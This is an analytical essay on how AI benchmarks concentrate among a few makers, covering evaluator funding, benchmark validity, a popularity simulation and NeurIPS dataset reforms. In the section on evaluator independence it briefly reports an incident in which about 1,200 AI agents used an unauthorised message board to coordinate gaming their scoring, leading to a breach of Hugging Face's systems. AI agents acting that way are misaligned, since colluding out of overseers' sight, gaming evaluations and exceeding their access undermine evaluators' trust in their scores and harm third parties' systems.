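- 166 that at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta reported when they released their main models

Three benchmarks are in all three groups, and another 65 are in two. Only 13 of the conference benchmarks are also in another group, so at most 13 of the 166 benchmarks that companies report, or 8%, had won this kind of academic recognition. By contrast, the counts imply that companies report 58 of the 106 benchmarks in the indices.

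The comparison probably exaggerates the separation. MMLU appeared at one of the six conferences in 2021, two years too early to be included in the conference group. GPQA, a popular set of graduate-level science questions from academic researchers, appeared at a conference that is not among the six. Companies may also have no use for many of the specialised benchmarks that conferences honour, however good they are. A fairer test would take every benchmark that companies report and classify it by who made it, which Barres and colleagues do not do.

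They report that they found no paper for 39 benchmarks, only a source such as a web page, blog post or code repository. All 39 must come from the indices or the companies' reports, which together contain 214 different benchmarks. So nearly a fifth of the benchmarks in those two groups became prominent without a conventional academic publication.

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted how many of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026 had reported scores on each benchmark. The table shows some of the paper's examples and is not a complete list of the most popular benchmarks.

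| Benchmark | Main makers | Models with a reported score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Mathematical Association of America | 61 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 56 |
| MMLU-Pro | A group led from the University of Waterloo | 47 |
| BrowseComp | OpenAI | 36 |
| SimpleQA | OpenAI | 27 |
| GSM8K | OpenAI | 10 |
| HumanEval | OpenAI | 4 |

AIME 2025 is a mathematics contest for American high-school students, and its makers have no particular standing in machine learning. Developers probably like it because the problems are new each year and every answer is a whole number, which makes grading trivial. OpenAI, one of the most famous companies in the field, made GSM8K and HumanEval, but developers have reported scores on them for few of these models because both have become too easy.

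Famous makers are still well represented, and SimpleQA and BrowseComp show that companies will use a direct competitor's test. But for language models, a benchmark's usefulness and difficulty seem to matter more than a university's name. Some of Zhu and colleagues work at Alibaba, which also develops models, though this should have little effect on a simple count of reported scores.

Changing who selects the benchmarks has not necessarily broadened what the benchmarks test. Barres and colleagues used a language model to look for features of working in an organisation, such as needing someone's approval or getting information from a colleague. The share of benchmarks described as having any of these features was similar in the indices (23%), the conference papers (22%) and the companies' reports (22%). Two of the researchers work at Mercor, a company that supplies expert work for training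 and testing AI, so they have a commercial interest in finding gaps. Even so, the similarity suggests that academics and companies can steer research in much the same direction without choosing the same benchmarks.

### Who pays the evaluators

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why good benchmarks may be short of money in the first place. Everyone who compares models benefits from a valid test, including people who never pay for it. If its maker receives only a fraction α of the total benefit V, the maker chooses the investment I that maximises

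αV(I) − C(I)

where C is the cost. Society would be better off with the investment that maximises V(I) − C(I). Suppose that the total benefit is 20√I and the cost is simply I, all in millions of dollars. The best investment for society is $100 million. A maker who receives half the benefit will invest only $25 million, and one who receives a tenth will invest $1 million.

This helps to explain why a group such as Epoch turns to an AI company for money. A developer gets benefits from a benchmark that the public doesn't, such as a good score for a product launch or an early look at its models' weaknesses. Esposito and Zhang argue that whoever controls benchmarks gains power over how AI progress is portrayed. Their model does not prove that developers use that power badly. Esposito is chief economist at micro1, a company that supplies expert workers, and the paper's evidence that such experts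 are scarce and valuable comes from micro1's data.

Cebrian and colleagues write that investors, policymakers and journalists increasingly use benchmark scores as shorthand for how good a system is, and warn that a few visible tests can inflate expectations. Economists have begun to study the link between benchmarks and investment. One example is *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. If scores attract investment, the people who set the tests have some influence over which companies get it.

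In late 2026 the argument about money spread from benchmarks to organisations that inspect AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter about "embedded evaluators", who would work inside AI companies much as resident inspectors work at nuclear power stations. One of the letter's conditions was that these evaluators be "meaningfully independent".

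In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the Forum's members meet this condition. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also give to charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The head of Guidelight, a member organisation, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme of a charity in this network. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if charities funded by investors in BP and Shell had set up those companies' inspectors.

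He borrows his standard from METR, a prominent evaluator. The test in its conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Many outsiders probably would, so his concern is serious by that standard. But he documents connections without identifying an evaluation that a funder changed. People who have worked at AI companies also know where to look for problems, and an evaluator that avoided all such people would lack expertise.

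METR's record provides one piece of evidence on the other side. In August 2026 it published an investigation that was embarrassing for OpenAI, whose AI agents were involved. As Barres and colleagues summarise the incident, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attempt to game how they were scored. This led to a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts models and datasets. However, outsiders can't tell from published reports what an evaluator decided not to investigate, and a funder's influence would be hardest to detect in those decisions.

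## What concentration costs and what would reduce it

If researchers choose a dataset partly for the credibility it gives them, they will sometimes pick one that suits their problem badly, even when its makers are honest and its funders raise no concerns. Readers may then draw conclusions that the score can't support.

### Borrowed tests

ImageNet's makers built it to test whether a model could recognise and locate objects, so each photograph is labelled with a right answer. Researchers who test image generators on ImageNet use the photographs as examples to imitate, and they need another way to score the results because a generated picture has no right answer. Many use the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones using a neural network itself trained on ImageNet.

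Image-generation papers usually borrow datasets made for other tasks. Koch and colleagues found that 7.49% of them used a dataset made for image generation. Among the area's most popular datasets, only FFHQ, a collection of faces, was originally made for that purpose.

Suppose a publisher wants a model to illustrate children's books and picks the one with the best ImageNet score. More than a hundred of the 1,000 classes in the usual version of ImageNet are dog breeds. Telling a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier is a good test of recognition, but a publisher who needs pictures of dragons and schoolchildren learns little from how well a model generates images of either breed.

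Borrowing a dataset from another task is sometimes reasonable. ImageNet may be ideal for someone who wants to generate photographs of everyday objects, and Koch and colleagues say that sharing datasets between tasks has been central to progress in methods. The 7.49% figure shows that borrowing is common, but how much harm it does depends on what people conclude from the scores.

The potential harm is clearer in face recognition. Koch and colleagues write that companies increasingly use benchmarks to judge whether an algorithm is ready for use, that police use the technology, and that many of the leading datasets contain significant racial and gender biases. Suppose 90% of the faces in a test belong to one group. Model A recognises 99% of that group and 80% of everyone else, so its overall accuracy is 97.1%. Model B recognises 97% of both groups. Model A ranks higher, although it fails on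 the smaller group almost seven times as often as Model B.

Any dataset can have this fault, but concentration makes it more serious because competitors who tune their models to the same test may all end up with the same weakness. Concentration also makes losing a dataset more disruptive. By 2021, two of the eight leading face-recognition datasets, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, were no longer officially available. Researchers who respect the withdrawals can't compare new models with the old results on those datasets.

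Concentration may also lead researchers to abandon ideas that need years of work before they score well on benchmarks, though nobody can count the abandoned ideas.

### What a score can support

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, much like an intelligence test. An employer who hires the people with the highest test scores assumes that the test measures general ability and that this ability matters for the job. The scores alone establish neither. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of such an argument as

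M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the extra assumptions, and I for the conclusion. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies".

The most modest conclusion from a benchmark score is that the model will make errors at about the same rate on new items of the same kind. This requires only statistical assumptions, such as that there are enough test items. Claiming that a high ImageNet score represents progress in image classification takes two more inferences. "Extrapolation" extends the result to other collections of images, and "conceptualization" extends it to the general ability to classify images.

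To check such a claim, Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a four-step procedure from psychological and educational testing:

1. State the intended conclusion.
2. List the conditions under which it would follow from the scores.
3. Gather evidence for and against those conditions.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

The publisher wants to conclude that one model draws better than another. This follows only if the photographs resemble the pictures the publisher needs and the scoring method agrees with human judgement. If a trial shows that people prefer the first model's animals but not its human figures, the publisher should conclude only that that model is better at animals.

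On this account, validity depends on the conclusion someone draws from a score, so no dataset is valid for every purpose. The experiments with new ImageNet test sets are good evidence that ImageNet ranks image classifiers sensibly, but a researcher who uses ImageNet to compare image generators has to justify that use separately. A famous dataset makes it tempting to skip the justification, because readers and reviewers already accept the name. Skipping it is probably the main scientific harm of choosing tests for their credibility, but the framework can't show how often researchers do this.

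### Whether makers justify their tests

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how carefully people design benchmarks. It reviews language-model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

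| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were trying to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Reused data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of a similar kind | 35.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even the benchmarks with definitions often had shaky ones. Nearly half of the definitions concerned something people disagree about, such as whether a model is "harmless". Almost every paper had at least one weakness.

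Two of the experts independently reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The percentages are therefore approximate, but statistical tests were too rare for differences in interpretation to explain the result.

Bean and colleagues give inconsistent figures for reused data. They first report that 42.6% of benchmarks reuse data from existing benchmarks and 38.2% take items from human exams and other existing sources. They later give 38.2% as the share that reuses either benchmarks or exams, which cannot be right if 42.6% reuse data from benchmarks. The larger figure, which comes from the main results, is probably more reliable.

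Reused questions can be unsuitable for their new purpose. Contestants in the AIME can't use calculators, so the questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model that answers them well might still fail with larger numbers. Reuse also makes it more likely that a model has already trained on the questions.

Reuse also means that counting benchmarks by name can understate the influence of older datasets. If a little-known university releases a benchmark that takes half its questions from MMLU, the university gets credit for every use, even though MMLU's makers wrote or selected half of the test.

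None of this shows that popular benchmarks are less valid than obscure ones. Bean and colleagues do not compare the two groups, and their sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The one popular benchmark they discuss at length is GSM8K, which they judge generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics but less convincing as a test of general logical reasoning. They also note that models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original ones have leaked into training data.

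Popularity could affect validity in either direction. A popular test is more likely to leak into training data, and developers have more reason to tune their models to it. But more people also look for its faults, and known flaws do less damage than unnoticed ones. Researchers could make the missing comparison without much difficulty by matching the experts' answers for the 445 benchmarks with how often later papers used each one.

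Another approach is to examine the scores themselves. If two benchmarks are both supposed to measure reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity), and scores on either should correlate less with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to 56 benchmarks.

### Would more benchmarks help?

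The obvious remedy for reliance on a few benchmarks is to make more of them. Cebrian and colleagues explored this with a simulation. At each step a new researcher arrives. With probability γ, the entry rate, she publishes a new benchmark. Otherwise she uses an existing one, and picks benchmark i with probability

Pᵢ = Aᵢ^α e^(−βOᵢ) / Σⱼ Aⱼ^α e^(−βOⱼ)

Here A is a running count of the benchmark's popularity, and O is its "over-fit debt", a measure of how stale it has become. Both rise by one whenever someone picks the benchmark, while the debts of all the others fall by 0.1. The exponent α has the same role as k in the earlier toy model, and Cebrian and colleagues set it to 1.5, so popularity counts more than proportionally. The penalty β determines how strongly researchers avoid overused tests.

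For example, suppose two benchmarks have counts of 400 and 100. Without a penalty, their weights are 400^1.5 = 8,000 and 100^1.5 = 1,000, so the next researcher has an 89% chance of picking the leader. If the leader has a debt of 50, its rival has none and β is 0.05, the leader's weight falls to about 657 and its chance of being picked falls to 40%.

Cebrian and colleagues ran each simulation for 10,000 steps, with penalties from 0 to 0.05 and entry rates from one in a million to one in 500. The penalty made little difference. With almost no entry, one benchmark took everything, whatever the penalty. When the entry rate reached about one in 10,000, the HHI fell below 0.2 and stayed low at higher rates.

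The formula seems unable to produce these results. At an entry rate of one in 10,000, a run of 10,000 steps adds one new benchmark on average. But an HHI below 0.2 requires at least six benchmarks, because five equal ones give exactly 0.2. Cebrian and colleagues don't state how many benchmarks they started with. If they started with several, it is unclear why one would take everything when no newcomer arrived but not when one did.

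The small effect of the penalty is just as puzzling. Suppose an established benchmark has been used 1,000 times in a row and a new one starts with a count of 1. Without a penalty, the next researcher has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of choosing the new one. With a penalty of 0.01, the older benchmark's debt of 1,000 divides its weight by about 22,000, and the new one's chance rises to 41%. Under the published formula, the penalty should matter a great deal, and new benchmarks should rarely succeed without it. The code is public, so someone could check whether it matches the paper.

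Even a corrected simulation could not test the prestige argument, because it does not specify who makes the new benchmarks. If one company published all of them, the HHI across benchmarks would fall while that company gained control of the field. The exponent of 1.5, which makes a lead tend to grow, is also an assumption.

Real researchers already create datasets much faster than the simulated ones do. The sample that Koch and colleagues used to study tasks had about one dataset for every 24 usages, roughly twenty times the highest entry rate in the simulation. Yet most usages went to a few datasets, because researchers adopt so few of the new ones, and a dataset that nobody uses doesn't widen the choice of credible tests.

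### The NeurIPS datasets track

The best-known reform has been to reward people for making datasets. In 2021, NeurIPS introduced a separate Datasets and Benchmarks track, which accepted 174 of 484 submissions (36%) that year. *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions reached 987 in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. The track's acceptance rate in 2024 was 25.3%, almost the same as the main conference's 25.8%.

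The track gives dataset makers a prestigious publication even if nobody later uses their dataset. This encourages people to build datasets and helps them turn the work into a career. The track seems to be succeeding. One of the four papers that NeurIPS named as the best of 2025 came from it, and NeurIPS reports that 84% of the papers the track accepted that year introduced new datasets. If the acceptance rate was close to the previous year's, that is more than 400 new datasets from one conference.

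But the track does much less to get datasets adopted, which is where most new ones fail. Koch and colleagues praised it in 2021 but warned that rewarding people for making datasets might not be enough to diversify the ones researchers use. No available study has followed the track's datasets to see whether they reduced concentration.

The published statistics do not break down authors by institution, so it is also unclear who gains from the track. Large laboratories may submit many of the papers. The track allows single-blind review, in which reviewers can see the authors' names, because according to NeurIPS it is often impossible to hide who made a dataset that is already online. The exception is reasonable, but the experiment at the web-search conference suggests it could favour famous authors and companies.

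Some of the track's newer rules may help lesser-known groups' datasets get adopted. Since 2025, authors have had to put their datasets in lasting public repositories with a standard machine-readable description, which makes an unknown group's dataset almost as easy to download as Google's. In a survey that year, 77% of 155 reviewers said the datasets were easy to access, but 11% judged the submission by the paper alone, without looking at the data.

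From 2026, NeurIPS (2026) also requires authors to document how they created a dataset and what its limitations are. Few authors did this in the standard format while it was optional. Researchers who read this documentation could better judge whether a borrowed dataset suits a new task.

The organisers are considering adding a "demonstrated impact" section to papers or review forms. This could reward datasets that people find useful, but it could also strengthen the Matthew effect, because a well-known laboratory can more easily get others to try its dataset before publication.

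### Money for less-resourced institutions

Koch and colleagues recommend significant funding for people at less-resourced institutions to create high-quality datasets. The funding would address the first step of the loop, where the cost of building a dataset keeps most groups out. It would help most if new datasets go unused because they are too small or poorly made, and less if researchers ignore good datasets because nobody they know uses them.

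Koch and colleagues report no results from a programme of this kind. Narrow winners of Dutch grants for young researchers went on to receive much more funding than narrow losers, which suggests that early money can have lasting effects. A grant to build a dataset might also help a small group win its next grant. But the Dutch study followed people's careers, and researchers can succeed without creating a popular dataset.

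Funders could also pay researchers to use the new datasets, as DARPA did with its speech tests. Suppose an established benchmark has 100 users and a new one has 1, and a funder pays 20 more groups to publish results on the new one. The new one then has 21 of 121 users, or 17%. If a benchmark's chance of attracting the next user is proportional to its number of users, the new one's chance is also 17%, and on average it keeps its share after the money runs out. With Cebrian and colleagues' exponent of 1.5, the chance is only 9%, so its share tends to shrink. Without an estimate of the real exponent, a funder can't tell whether temporary support would be enough.

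Cebrian and colleagues suggest funding collaborations between institutions, which is cheaper than building up each one separately. This might reduce concentration less than it appears to in the figures. If a famous laboratory adds four small universities to a project and divides the credit equally, its measured share falls to a fifth even if it still makes all the decisions.

Popularity may also be the wrong goal for some of these datasets. A good collection of Swahili speech could be very valuable to people who build tools for Swahili speakers, even if it never has nearly as many users as ImageNet. The chairs of the NeurIPS track similarly argue that a dataset filling a gap in a small area may be worth as much as one for a well-established problem. Funding that produced such datasets would have succeeded in widening what researchers can study, even though the Gini coefficient might rise.

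### Plural evaluation

Researchers could rely less on any single score instead of changing who makes benchmarks. Koch and colleagues support reporting other qualities alongside accuracy, such as a model's size, energy use and fairness, and adding qualitative analysis. This could make credibility depend less on high scores on famous datasets. For example, a model with a mediocre ImageNet score could still impress readers if it runs on a phone.

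Using several datasets has a similar purpose. Cebrian and colleagues argue that a portfolio of complementary tests would make claims about AI more robust. They compared the twenty benchmarks they ranked most influential with the core of HELM, a collection that Stanford researchers designed for broad coverage. Only MMLU, GSM8K and MATH were in both. This shows that a careful selection need not follow popularity. It also suggests that a test doesn't automatically become influential by being included in a respected collection, although the two lists cover somewhat different periods and kinds of task.

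Extra tests cost money, so a rule requiring many of them would hurt small laboratories most. Researchers who can choose their tests may report only those on which they do well. And if everyone adopts the same collection of tests and combines the results into one score, as happened with GLUE, the collection's makers gain the influence that a single benchmark's makers used to have.

Researchers who want to report on bias, unfairness or toxic language also have few established tests to choose from. Of the 134 benchmarks that Cebrian and colleagues studied, 13 tested explicitly for bias or unfairness and 4 for toxic language.

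It is not known whether plural evaluation reduces concentration. It could give readers a better picture of a model even if the most popular datasets remained just as dominant. That would address some of the harm from concentration without changing who holds the prestige.

### Auditing benchmarks

An audit checks whether a benchmark's labels are correct, whether its questions have leaked, and whether it measures what people think it does. Audits address researchers' tendency to treat repeated use of a dataset as proof of its quality. Cebrian and colleagues suggest funding audits, and Bean and colleagues offer a checklist that could be applied to existing benchmarks as well as new ones.

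Because a handful of datasets get so much of the use, a few careful audits could help thousands of researchers. In a field as scattered as satellite research, checking every benchmark would be impractical.

Auditors have had few professional rewards, because a paper that criticizes someone else's dataset offers no new model or record score. NeurIPS has tried to change this. In 2026 it renamed its track Evaluations and Datasets, and it now explicitly invites audits, failed replications and critiques of existing benchmarks. Submissions need not "beat a baseline". *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) examines how the track's contributors manage their datasets.

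Audits find errors, but it is unclear whether they change which datasets people use. ImageNet's use kept rising for two years after researchers published new labels for its test images in 2020, and its later decline may have had more to do with the move to language models.

SWE-bench Verified is a more encouraging example, since OpenAI gave up a benchmark it had helped create, partly because its own audit found faults in it. But OpenAI had far more influence than most auditors over which scores other companies reported. If a small university had found the same faults, companies might have gone on advertising their scores.
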